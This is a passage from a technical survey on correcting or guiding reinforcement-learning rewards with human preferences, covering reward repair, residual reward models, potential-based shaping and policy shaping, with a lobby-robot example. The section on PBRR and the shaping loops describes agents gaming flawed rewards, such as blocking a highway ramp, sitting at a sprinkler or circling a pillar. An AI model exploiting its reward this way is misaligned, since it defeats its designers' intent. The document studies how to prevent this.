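A manager compares a 20-second delivery that has one close pass with a 26-second delivery that has none, and prefers the second. Its reward must then be at least as high:

−26w₁ ≥ −20w₁ − w₂

This simplifies to w₂ ≥ 6w₁, so a close pass is at least as bad as six seconds of delay. The manager also prefers the 20-second delivery with a close pass to a 32-second delivery without one, which gives w₂ ≤ 12w₁. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, and it now lies between 6 and 12. A question about a nine-second delay would halve this range, and two more questions would narrow it to less than a second.

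With more outcomes, each answer cuts a region of possible weights with a flat plane through the origin. In general, if Δx is the difference between the two trajectories' outcomes, with each outcome signed so that more is better, the constraint is

s Δxᵀw ≥ 0

where s is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 if they prefer the second. Shi and Knox choose each plane to pass through a central point of the remaining region. The number of questions then grows roughly in proportion to the number of outcomes, and only logarithmically with the precision required.

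To place the planes where they want them, Shi and Knox make up outcomes instead of recording trajectories, and ask people which outcome they would rather have. These questions bring back some of the difficulty that Roijers and colleagues saw in hypothetical trade-offs, though choosing between two concrete deliveries is easier than naming a weight. Shi and Knox suggest rounding the numbers to make them easier to read. They report no experiments, so it is still unknown how well people answer such questions.

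Mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose a close pass is really worth nine seconds to the manager, who carelessly chooses the fast delivery in the first question. That answer caps the ratio at 6 and permanently rules out the true value. Every later question concerns a delay shorter than six seconds, so the manager's honest answers push the estimate up toward 6 without contradicting the mistake. Shi and Knox present the absence of conflicts as an advantage, but here it hides the error. In MORAL, a wrong answer only makes the true weights less likely, and later answers can restore them. A designer using inequalities could repeat some early questions as a check.

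The manager may also be unable to choose. Most programs discard such answers, but Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat "incomparable" as information about where objectives conflict. Their model allows four answers: the first clip, the second clip, equally good, and incomparable. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first clip's advantage on each of two objectives. The four answers receive these scores:

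- first clip: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second clip: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The constants α, β and γ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers. Each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, the person chooses a clip that is two points better on both objectives 73 percent of the time. If the clip is two points better on speed and two points worse on comfort, the person answers "incomparable" 82 percent of the time.

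This method makes fitting harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model meeting their basic requirements for these four answers has a convex loss, so training can get stuck on scores that are not the best fit. The method also recovers a separate reward for each objective, but not how to weigh them against each other. If the managers call the fast and slow routes across the lobby incomparable, the robot still needs a floor on one objective, a ranking of the objectives or a set of weights to choose a route.

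## Correcting a flawed environment reward with preferences

When a designer uses preferences to correct the environment reward, that reward is a first guess at the intended objective, preferences show where the guess is wrong, and the agent should maximize the corrected reward. Weights, floors and rankings all assume that the designer values both signals and has to trade one against the other, but there is no such trade-off here.

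Using preferences to correct the environment reward can make the learning problem smaller, because the correction has to cover only what that reward gets wrong. If the only error in a lobby robot's reward is a missing penalty for close passes, relatively few comparisons might be enough.

### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a written reward is evidence about what the designer wants, and that an agent should interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer expects a robot to drive over grass and dirt, and writes a reward that favors dirt. If the robot then encounters lava and takes the reward literally, it may drive in, because the reward doesn't penalize lava. But a lava penalty would not have changed the robot's behavior on grass and dirt, so its absence is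 no evidence that the designer considers lava harmless.

Their model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in the test environment)

The return here is what the agent would earn under the true reward by following the written reward. The number β represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

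Suppose the lobby robot's designer chose between two rewards. The first subtracts one point per second, and the second also subtracts ten points per close pass. The designer chose the first. The robot initially assigns equal probability to each being what the managers want, and β is 0.5.

If the designer tested the robot in an empty lobby, both rewards would have led to the same 20-second route with no close passes, so the designer's choice between them leaves the robot's belief at 50 percent. If there were visitors in the way, the first reward would have led to the fast route and the second to the slow one. A designer who cares only about time would then write the first reward with 95 percent probability, and one who also minds close passes would do so with 12 percent probability. Given the first reward, the robot could be 89 percent sure that only time matters.

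A robot tested in the empty lobby now meets its first visitors. Averaged over the two possible rewards, the fast route between the visitors is worth −25 and the slow route around them −26, so a robot maximizing expected reward would take the fast route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case. The fast route could be worth as little as −30, while the slow route is worth −26 under both rewards, so the robot takes the slow route.

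In tests on small grid maps, this method kept agents away from lava that the designer had not considered. It helped even when the agent had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. Every method did worse when the written reward relied on a terrain classifier trained without lava.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method requires the agent to know which rewards the designer could have chosen and how it would behave under each one. Worst-case planning also needs a common zero point for the candidate rewards, because otherwise one that is lower by a constant would always count as the worst case. It also makes the agent avoid anything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold. The inference can show where a written reward is unreliable, but it can't determine what the designer wants there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that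 asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to solving this problem.

### Learning the correction

Comparisons are one way to ask those questions. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep the written reward fixed and train a neural network to correct it:

r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

Here r⁰ is the prior reward, meaning whatever reward the designer has before training, and r′ is the learned correction. The correction network takes the state, the action and the value of the prior reward as input.

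This has the same form as a weighted sum with λ = 1, but the Bradley–Terry model now applies to the total reward. Suppose the managers choose the clip with the wide berth 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of one point. If the prior reward favors the close pass by half a point, the correction has to favor the wide berth by 1.5 points. If the prior reward already favors the wide berth by half a point, the correction has to add only another half point. If a reward model were instead trained separately, it would learn a lead of one point in both cases, and adding it to the prior reward would give a total lead of half a point in the first case and 1.5 points in the second, rather than the one point that the managers' choices imply.

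Cao and colleagues derive the method by assuming that the true reward is probably close to the prior reward. With a normal distribution of standard deviation σ around r⁰, the most probable correction minimizes

loss = L_pref + (r′)² / 2σ²

where L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss. In practice they replace the second term with a hard limit. A tanh function, which flattens out at both ends, keeps the correction at each step between −1 and 1.

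The prior reward therefore can't be much larger than that, or the correction couldn't cancel it. The program divides the prior reward by its standard deviation whenever that exceeds 1, but this may not be enough for rare, large rewards. If the lobby robot gets 100 points at the desk and zero on the other 19 steps, the standard deviation is about 22. The scaled reward at the desk is still 4.6, and the correction could remove at most one point of it.

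The training loop follows PEBBLE's, with two changes. The policy skips the initial practice in reaching unfamiliar states, because the prior reward already gives it some direction. The program also stores each step's prior reward, and whenever new answers change the correction, it rescores the stored steps with the total reward.

Keeping the prior reward fixed matters if it is a neural network. On a task where a robot arm presses a button, Cao and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations. When they retrained the same network on preferences, the success rate stalled at 20 percent because the network almost stopped changing after the switch to a different loss. The success rate reached 100 percent when they instead froze the network and learned a separate correction.

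### Wrong answers and wrong priors

Cao and colleagues tried three kinds of prior reward: formulas written by hand, code written by GPT-5 and rewards learned from demonstrations. Across eight simulated tasks, each kind led to better results overall than PEBBLE. On two arm tasks, agents trained on a prior alone succeeded at most 60 percent of the time. Adding a correction raised this to 100 percent, even when the prior rewarded only moving the hand toward the object. For a walking robot, GPT-5 wrote a reward that gave half its maximum for standing still. The correction had to cancel that first, so the robot learned more slowly than with a simple reward for staying upright.

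A prior reward also limits the damage from incorrect answers. The table shows success rates on the button task when a simulated teacher reversed some of its answers at random.

| Source of the reward | 10% of answers wrong | 15% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences alone | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written prior and correction | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5's prior and correction | 91.3% | 48.7% |
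| Prior from demonstrations and correction | 46.5% | 28.8% |

With the hand-written prior, success barely fell when 10 percent of the answers were wrong, probably because the prior kept the arm moving toward the button while the correction was still unreliable. When 15 percent were wrong, success fell by more than half. These results come from a single, fairly easy task, and errors that were all biased in the same direction could be harder to overcome.

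One test reversed the prior reward, so that the arm earned more for staying away from the button. An agent trained on this reward alone learned nothing useful, but with a correction it reached 100 percent success. Within 50,000 steps, by which time the teacher had given about 500 answers, the total reward agreed with nearly all of the true preferences. The reversed reward was wrong everywhere but still informative, because the correction network receives the prior's value as an input and can learn that lower is better. On a door-unlocking task, however, the agent with the reversed prior learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which had no prior.

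The researchers also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm. They tested each policy at several points in training, with 20 real attempts for each of five training runs. After 800,000 steps, their method succeeded in 95 percent of attempts to push a block, compared with 90 percent for PEBBLE. On the harder task of picking up the block, their method succeeded in 95 percent of attempts and PEBBLE in none. A program answered all the preference queries during training, so the results show that the learned behavior carries over to a physical arm, but they don't show that people could have taught it.

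People did provide the answers in one simulated test, in which an arm had to open a window. Five volunteers compared clips, with a budget of 400 comparisons. The arm learned faster and succeeded more often with a prior and a correction than with PEBBLE. However, the screen showed each clip's total true reward above the video, as a reference for close calls. As in the delivery game, this may have shifted people's choices toward summed reward. Cao and colleagues point to comparisons in which most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower number, so the volunteers weren't simply picking the higher one. The display doesn't obviously favor either method, but 400 human answers given without it might have been less useful.

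### Repairing a reward that the agent exploits

Most of these priors at least pointed the robot toward its goal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studies written rewards that seem reasonable but produce very bad behavior when an agent maximizes them. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), also adds a learned correction g to the written reward, but it differs in which trajectories people compare and how it fits the correction.

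PBRR needs a reference policy, which can be a set of simple rules or an imitation of how people have done the task before. Each round has four steps:

1. A policy trains on the current reward, which in the first round is the written one.
2. The program records trajectories from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. A person compares pairs made up of one trajectory from each.
4. The program fits the correction to all the answers so far.

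If the trained policy exploits an error in the reward, the reference policy probably doesn't, so comparing the two exposes the error. The loss for fitting the correction has three parts:

loss = L_pref + a L⁺ + b L⁻

L⁺ = average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)², over pairs that the written reward ranks correctly

L⁻ = average of g(τ)² for the preferred trajectory, over pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly

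Here g(τ) is the total correction along trajectory τ. The first part makes the corrected reward fit people's choices. L⁺ discourages changes on pairs that the written reward ranks correctly. On pairs it ranks incorrectly, L⁻ discourages changes to the preferred trajectory's reward, so the program mostly fixes the error by lowering the other trajectory's reward. Both a and b equal 10 divided by the number of pairs that the written reward ranks correctly. They shrink as answers accumulate, so preferences can eventually override both restrictions.

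### Why lower the bad behavior's reward?

Suppose the lobby robot could also take a 25-second route along the wall, which the managers would like best. The written reward gives 30 points to the fast route, 25 to the wall route and 24 to the slow route. The reference policy takes the slow route, which a manager prefers to the fast one.

The program could fit this answer by raising the slow route to 31 points. The robot would then take the slow route and have no reason to try the wall. If the program instead lowers the fast route to 23, the wall route has the highest reward and the robot tries it next. One comparison has led the robot to the best route, which nobody had seen before. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that in an idealized problem of this kind with n options, PBRR needs one comparison, while comparing random pairs needs n/2 on average.

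This works because the written reward overrated the bad route and ranked the others well. It can fail if the written reward underrates the best behavior. For example, the managers might like a back corridor even more than the wall route, but the corridor earns only 20 points. After the first repair, the robot takes the wall route. The managers prefer it to the slow route, and the written reward already ranks them that way, so the correction doesn't change and the robot never tries the corridor.

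Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high for bad behavior. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies a less obvious form of this error, in which a bad behavior's reward is above the policy's starting average but below the best behavior's reward. Training can then stall around the bad behavior. Lowering the fast route's reward only slightly below the others might therefore leave the robot stuck on that route for a while.

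### Four tasks with exploitable rewards

PBRR was tested on four simulated tasks from an existing set of reward-hacking benchmarks. Each task has a flawed written reward and a true reward for grading the agents.

| Task | Flaw in the written reward | What an agent learns from it | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic lockdowns | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when infections are low | Imitates real governments |
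| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Counts the cost of treatment instead of health risk | Saves money at the expense of health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller |
| Controlling self-driving cars near a highway ramp | Measures average speed instead of commute time | Blocks the ramp so that highway traffic moves freely | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Gives reward at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes |

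The experiments compared PBRR with five alternatives. One used no preferences and maximized the written reward with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Two learned a reward from scratch, and two learned a correction by Cao and colleagues' method. In each pair, one used the penalty and the other did not.

After two rounds of repair, PBRR was well ahead of every alternative on three tasks and tied with learning a reward from scratch on the fourth, the traffic task. With more comparisons, it matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks and usually gave steadier results. It also outperformed its reference policy on all four. A randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well in most cases, which suggests that the reference policy mainly has to show different behavior, even if that behavior is poor.

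PBRR doesn't strictly require the written reward to be too generous. In the insulin task, the written reward penalizes good treatment for its monetary cost, yet PBRR still outperformed the alternatives. When the researchers altered the tomato task to penalize visits to three of the nine tomatoes, PBRR again approached the best possible result but needed more comparisons.

These results are averages over only three training runs. A program supplied all the answers, sampling each one from a Bradley–Terry model based on the trajectories' true returns. It compared every recorded trajectory from one policy with every one from the other, so a single round took 361 comparisons on the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 on the insulin task and 6,241 on the lockdown task. If a person needed 30 seconds to judge two lockdown histories, one round would take 52 hours. PBRR needs fewer answers than the alternatives,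 but the tests don't show that it would work with the few hundred that most human studies collect.

### A guarantee and its limits

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if two successive rounds produce the same trained policy, it performs at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. By the second round, people have already compared that policy's trajectories with the reference policy's, and the repaired reward is consistent with all their answers. Because the policy is optimal under the repaired reward, its trajectories have zero regret. If people had preferred a reference trajectory, that trajectory would need to have less than zero regret, which is impossible.

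The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- People judge whole trajectories by regret and never make mistakes.
- They compare every trajectory that either policy could produce.
- The program fits the reward with the regret model, and the result matches every answer.
- Training finds the best policy for the repaired reward.
- The weights a and b fade to zero.

The experiments didn't meet all of these conditions. The simulated teacher saw only a sample of trajectories, judged them by summed reward and made random errors. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the policy ever stops changing, and it is weak if the reference policy is poor. A second result bounds the total shortfall from the best policy over many rounds, but it applies to a version of PBRR with extra exploration, which the researchers did not test.

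To check whether the repaired rewards were reliable, the researchers used them to train new policies from different random starting points. The new policies did nearly as well as possible on the traffic, insulin and lockdown tasks. Training them for longer than the policies used during the repair gave the same or better results for traffic and lockdowns, but performance on the insulin task eventually fell. The corrections covered behavior that policies had reached in the original training time, and longer training may have led to errors that no comparison had exposed. A designer without the true reward would have no automatic way to notice the decline. The researchers recommend training a new policy for only as long as those used during the repair.

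### Why the two studies disagree

Cao and colleagues found that a learned correction could overcome even a reversed prior reward, but in tests by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the same approach often performed poorly even after many comparisons. The tomato task helps explain the difference.

The agent's initial reward sends it straight to the sprinkler, past three tomatoes. Cao and colleagues' method compares the agent's own trajectories with each other. Trajectories that water more of those three tomatoes are preferred, so the correction raises the reward in that part of the grid and gives the agent even more reason to stay there. The agent never visits the tomatoes in the top half, so no comparison can show that they are worth watering.

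A flawed reward is easier to correct in the robot-arm tasks. Most of the priors move the hand toward the object, so the clips contain better and worse attempts at the real task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this explains the earlier success. The reversed prior fits this explanation less well, because it pushes the arm the wrong way. But even poor clips differ in how close the hand gets to the button, and a few hundred comparisons can reveal that the prior has the wrong sign. In the tomato task, by contrast, comparing more trips to the sprinkler reveals nothing about the rest of the grid. Whether the agent's behavior exposes the error may therefore matter more than how wrong the reward is.

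Other differences between the studies could also have contributed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and mostly compared whole trajectories instead of short clips. But when they gave Cao and colleagues' method the three-part loss, it still needed more comparisons than PBRR on every task except traffic. PBRR with the ordinary loss was less stable and performed worse on all four tasks. In the tomato task, it raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did and then copied that policy instead of finding the remaining tomatoes. The choice of comparisons and the bias toward lowering rewards both seem to matter.

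The lobby robot could have the same problem. Its environment reward brings it to the desk, so comparisons among its own deliveries can teach it to slow down near visitors or to avoid hitting chairs. But if every delivery goes between the two people in conversation, none of those comparisons includes a route that goes well around them. An older, slower robot that follows the wall would provide one, even if the managers wouldn't want to keep that robot.

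## Guiding learning with human feedback while keeping the goal fixed

Guidance is meant to help the agent earn the environment reward sooner without changing which behavior counts as best, as a correction would. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) write that their model of a trainer's approval "provides guidance but not an objective". Guidance suits tasks where the environment reward is right but hard to earn by trial and error.

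### When praise is added as a reward

Adding human approval to the environment reward can accidentally change the goal. Suppose the lobby robot again earns 50 points per delivery and loses one per second. To speed up learning, a manager gives it three points of praise for every step toward the desk and nothing for steps away. A lap around a pillar takes four one-second steps, two of them toward the desk. Each lap earns six points of praise and loses four for time, so the robot gains two points per lap and does best by circling forever.

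*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle rider was rewarded for progress toward a goal. The rider circled repeatedly to collect that reward and never reached the goal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that rewards written by language models can cause a similar problem, because a bonus that repeats at every step can favor longer episodes.

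The trouble comes from adding up people's approval over many steps. Knox and Stone argue that approval is more like an action value, an estimate of how well things will go after an action, than a reward. A manager who praises a robot for turning toward the desk is already considering the rest of the trip, so if the robot adds up the praise, it counts the same prospect repeatedly. TAMER, their method for learning from approval alone, avoids this because the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval and never adds approval up across steps.

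### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that can't change the goal. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the environment reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

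[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and only the first and last potentials remain. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence where it starts, so every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

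Suppose the potential in the lobby is −3 times the number of steps between the robot and the desk. It is −60 at the street door, 20 steps away, and zero at the desk. A step toward the desk still gains three points, but a step away now loses three. The lap around the pillar gains six points, loses six, and loses another four for time, so circling now lowers the robot's total by four. Every completed delivery gains exactly 60 points. This raises the fast route from 30 to 90 and the slow route from 24 to 84, so the gap between them is still six.

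Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, any other change to the reward can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. The guarantee for the potential-based form has conditions of its own:

- The potential depends on the state and not on the action.
- The shaping term uses the same discount factor as the agent.
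- The potential is zero where an episode ends.
- Without discounting, every policy must eventually finish the episode.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why the third condition matters. Suppose an agent can end an episode in a state with no reward and a potential of 1,000, or in one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, reaching the first is worth 990 and reaching the second about 110, so the agent chooses the state with no environment reward. The same can happen when a program stops a run after a time limit. The designer then has to set the potential to zero for the state where the run stopped, even if the agent passes through that state in other runs.

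The theorem doesn't address learning speed, which depends on the potential. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, notes that the ideal potential is V\*(s), the highest return obtainable from each state. The shaped reward for an action is then, on average, its optimal advantage, so the agent doesn't have to look ahead. Nobody knows V\* before training, but a rough estimate based on, for example, the distance to the goal can still help.

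Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its action values. This also shows why a bad estimate does no permanent harm, since the potential acts as a first guess that experience can correct.

### Eight ways to use a trainer's approval

In 2010, Knox and Stone compared potential-based shaping with seven alternatives. They used Mountain Car, a task in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The environment reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top. Nineteen people had already trained cars by giving approval, and the researchers chose two of the resulting models of that approval, one of roughly average quality and the best one. They kept each model fixed and combined it with SARSA(λ),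 an algorithm that estimates action values from the environment reward.

In the table, Ĥ(s, a) is the approval the model predicts for an action, and w is a weight that shrinks by 2 percent after each episode.

| How the agent uses predicted approval | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Adds wĤ to the environment reward | Better than SARSA(λ) alone |
| 2. Treats Ĥ as an extra input when estimating action values | Worse |
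| 3. Starts its action values at a multiple of Ĥ | Small, inconsistent gain |
| 4. Adds a constant multiple of Ĥ to the action values, both when choosing and when learning | Better |
| 5. Gains an extra action, "do what the trainer would like most" | Much better with the best model, much worse with the typical one |
| 6. Adds wĤ to the action values only when choosing | Best overall |
| 7. Lets the approval model choose the action, with a probability that fades | Close behind |
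| 8. Turns Ĥ into a potential | Little effect |

Method 6, later called action biasing, collected the most reward over 500 episodes with both models and roughly tied for the best final performance. Only methods 6 and 7 collected more reward over the whole run than an agent that followed the best trainer's model alone. When the researchers gave SARSA(λ) twice as many episodes, almost all the combinations that had beaten it after 500 were still ahead, so the gains did not come only from a faster start.

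Action biasing keeps the goal fixed because human approval affects only which actions the agent tries. The agent still learns its action values from the environment reward, and as the weight on approval fades, those values increasingly determine its actions. Method 1 avoids the theorem's restriction on added rewards because its weight also fades.

Potential-based shaping requires a number for each state, but trainers approve of actions. Knox and Stone used the highest predicted approval in each state as its potential, and they suspect that this left little information. In Mountain Car, a trainer might praise the right move as warmly at the bottom of the valley as near the top, so the highest approval would be about the same everywhere and the potentials would barely differ. Knox and Stone add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not need information about states. The weak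 result is therefore stronger evidence against deriving potentials from approval than against potentials from other sources. Mountain Car also violates one of the theorem's conditions, because some policies never reach the top.

The initial estimates of the action values also mattered. SARSA(λ) alone did best when they started at zero, which is optimistic in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. But starting at zero undermines the trainer's guidance. When the trainer steers the car toward a good action, that action's estimate falls from zero to, say, −50, while untried actions stay at zero and look better. Starting at about −120 solved this, because the estimates for good actions then rose as the agent tried them.

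The comparison is limited because Knox and Stone used one small task and two trainers' models, and reported the best of the four to six settings they tried for each method that needed one.

### A second task and training at any time

In 2012, Knox and Stone retested the four most successful methods on Mountain Car and on balancing a pole on a moving cart. Methods 6 and 7 again did best on both tasks and were the least sensitive to the choice of weight. Method 4 did clearly worse. Adding approval to the reward, the most common suggestion at the time, had no significant effect on the pole task, even at the best weight tested. Across the experiments, methods did better the more directly they influenced the choice of action, and worse the more they interfered with what the agent learned from each step.

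A weight that fades on a schedule assumes that the training by people is already over. Knox and Stone therefore let a trainer step in at any point, with a weight that depends on where feedback has recently been given:

w = c(e · f) / (sum of f)

Here f lists how active each feature is in the current situation, e records on a scale from 0 to 1 how recently someone gave training while each feature was active, and c is a constant. If the managers have just coached the robot by the elevators, approval counts heavily there and hardly at all near the street door. Without further training, e fades and so does the influence of approval.

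Agents trained this way outperformed SARSA(λ) on both tasks, including when training began only after 20 or 25 episodes of independent learning. But each condition had just three runs, and one of the researchers was the trainer.

### Feedback as evidence about the best action

Action biasing still treats approval as a quantity, so somebody has to decide how many points of value one "good" is worth. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, instead treat each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. Their method, Advise, assumes that the person knows the best action and that each label is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a best action is

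Cᐞ / (Cᐞ + (1 − C)ᐞ), where the exponent ᐞ stands for Δ

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 80 percent, and two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give 94 percent. At C = 0.5, the labels carry no information, so the formula always gives 50 percent.

The agent also uses the environment reward to estimate how likely each action is to be best. It multiplies these probabilities by those from the human labels, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the lobby robot can take an east or a west corridor. Its own experience gives the east corridor a 30 percent chance of being better, but people's labels give it 94 percent. The combined probability is 87 percent. If further experience lowers the robot's own estimate to 1 percent, the combined probability falls to 14 percent. The two sources need no separate weights, because each one's influence depends on how strongly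 its probabilities favor one action.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, and a program gave the labels. In the scores below, 0 means doing no better than learning without feedback, and 1 means earning the maximum possible reward.

| Method | Pac-Man, perfect labels | Frogger, perfect labels | Pac-Man, moderate labels | Frogger, moderate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
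| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Adding feedback to the reward | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Letting the feedback model choose | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

"Moderate" means that the program labeled half the actions and was right 80 percent of the time. Advise was clearly better with perfect labels, but action biasing did better in Pac-Man with moderate ones. The agents that added feedback to the reward also had the old problem with loops. When labels were rare or unreliable, Pac-Man moved back and forth between two squares until a ghost came near.

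On a larger Frogger board with 33,360 states, the other three methods had almost no effect with the settings that had worked on the small board. Advise still helped, because C describes the labels and doesn't depend on the size of the task. However, the designer has to estimate C, and an estimate of 0.55 when the true value was 0.8 removed most of the benefit. An estimate that is too high can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare.

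Unlike a fading weight, Advise doesn't guarantee that the goal stays fixed. Its formula treats labeling errors as random, so the effect of consistent labels compounds. At C = 0.8, ten more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give odds of about a million to one that an action is right. If the managers keep praising a route that earns less environment reward, the robot may continue to take it, depending on whether the labels or the environment rewards first produce a near-certain choice.

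### Preferences that guide exploration

Comparisons can guide an agent too. LOPE, the method of Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, is meant for tasks where the agent may never stumble on a reward by chance. It has no reward model. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent records a batch of trajectories.
2. It makes a small change to its policy to increase the environment return.
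3. It makes a second small change, so that its trajectories visit places more like those in a stored set of preferred trajectories.
4. Someone compares the new trajectories with the stored ones, and the program keeps the best eight.

In one test, an agent on a 26-by-36 grid had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a treasure, which gave the only reward. LOPE learned this faster than every alternative. The agent never found the treasure without step 3. When step 2 was removed instead, it found the treasure but was slow to learn the best route. In another test, a four-legged robot had to walk through a maze. LOPE learned to reach the goal, while PEBBLE never earned any reward.

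The preferences in these tests came from a rule that favored trajectories that passed certain landmarks, such as the key and the door, in fewer steps. This feedback is probably better than most people would give. In a grid test with label error rates of up to 30 percent, performance was best with no errors. The analysis behind LOPE also assumes that preferred behavior earns more environment reward than the current policy. If people prefer other behavior, Step 3 will keep moving the policy away from the environment's goal, because it continues throughout training.

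### Tests with deep networks

The guarantees for shaping come from theory about exact solutions, and most of the early tests used small tasks. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tried potential-based shaping with deep networks on seven simulated robot-arm tasks. As in *RL-VLM-F*, they trained a preference model r on a vision-language model's comparisons of images, but they used a small model and turned the scores into a potential:

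Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s)), or 0 where the episode ends

The function σ keeps the potential between 0 and 0.9, below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Using comparisons of two images also avoids the weakness that Knox and Stone found, because each comparison is a judgment about states.

The researchers compared this with adding the learned scores directly to the environment reward. On five tasks where the labels were better than chance, the potential always sped up learning. Direct addition helped about as much on two of them but interfered with learning on the other three. Label accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since direct addition helped with opening a window, where 55 percent of labels were correct, but interfered with turning on a burner, where 70 percent were. Which mistakes the labels contain may matter more than how many there are.

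On the other two tasks, opening a drawer and a door, the labels were no better than guessing, but the potential still gave a slight improvement. Müller and Kudenko then replaced the vision-language model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and ran the door task 20 times at each accuracy level. With mostly wrong labels, the agent learned more slowly at first than with no shaping. But it still learned to open the door, even when every label was wrong, and eventually did better than the unshaped agent. The researchers suggest that a bad potential may at least have made the agent explore more.

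These potentials changed during training as new labels came in. Earlier theory covers some changing potentials, and Müller and Kudenko recalculated the stored shaping rewards after each change. Still, Bahrpeyma finds little theory about how a changing shaping reward interacts with neural networks and stored experience. The theorem also covers only which policies are best, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

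*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) converts any shaping reward into one that leaves the best policies unchanged. With exploration bonuses as the shaping reward, it improved on earlier methods in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The method might suit approval signals, which also concern actions, but this would need testing. For policy shaping, *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, replaced the count of labels with a neural network and matched or beat the alternatives on average in simulation. There is still little evidence from real people. *CueLearner* (2025) used simulated teachers to compare ways of guiding exploration, and used actual human feedback only for a final navigation test on a real robot.

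### When the environment reward is wrong

This approach assumes that the environment reward should take precedence when it conflicts with human preferences. In the lobby it shouldn't, because it gives 30 points to the fast route between the two visitors and 24 to the slow route around them. Suppose the managers express their dislike of the fast route as a potential of −10 beside a visitor and 0 elsewhere. The robot loses ten points as it approaches the visitors and regains them as it leaves, so the fast route is still worth 30. With an ordinary ten-point penalty, the fast route would be worth only 20, and the robot would go around.

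Action biasing only delays the result. Suppose the robot has learned that the fast route is worth six points more than the slow one, the slow route's predicted approval is one point higher, and the weight on predicted approval starts at 10. The robot goes around the visitors at first. After 26 deliveries the weight falls below 6, and the robot starts going between them. Managers who approved the robot as courteous after watching its first week would not expect this change.

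The property that protects an agent from bad advice also prevents good advice from changing its goal. Müller and Kudenko's agent learned the environment's goal even when every label was wrong. By the same theorem, it would have kept to that goal if the reward had been mistaken and every label right. To make the lobby robot keep its distance permanently, the managers have to change the reward itself, with a penalty or a learned correction.

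## Learning a policy from both signals without a reward model

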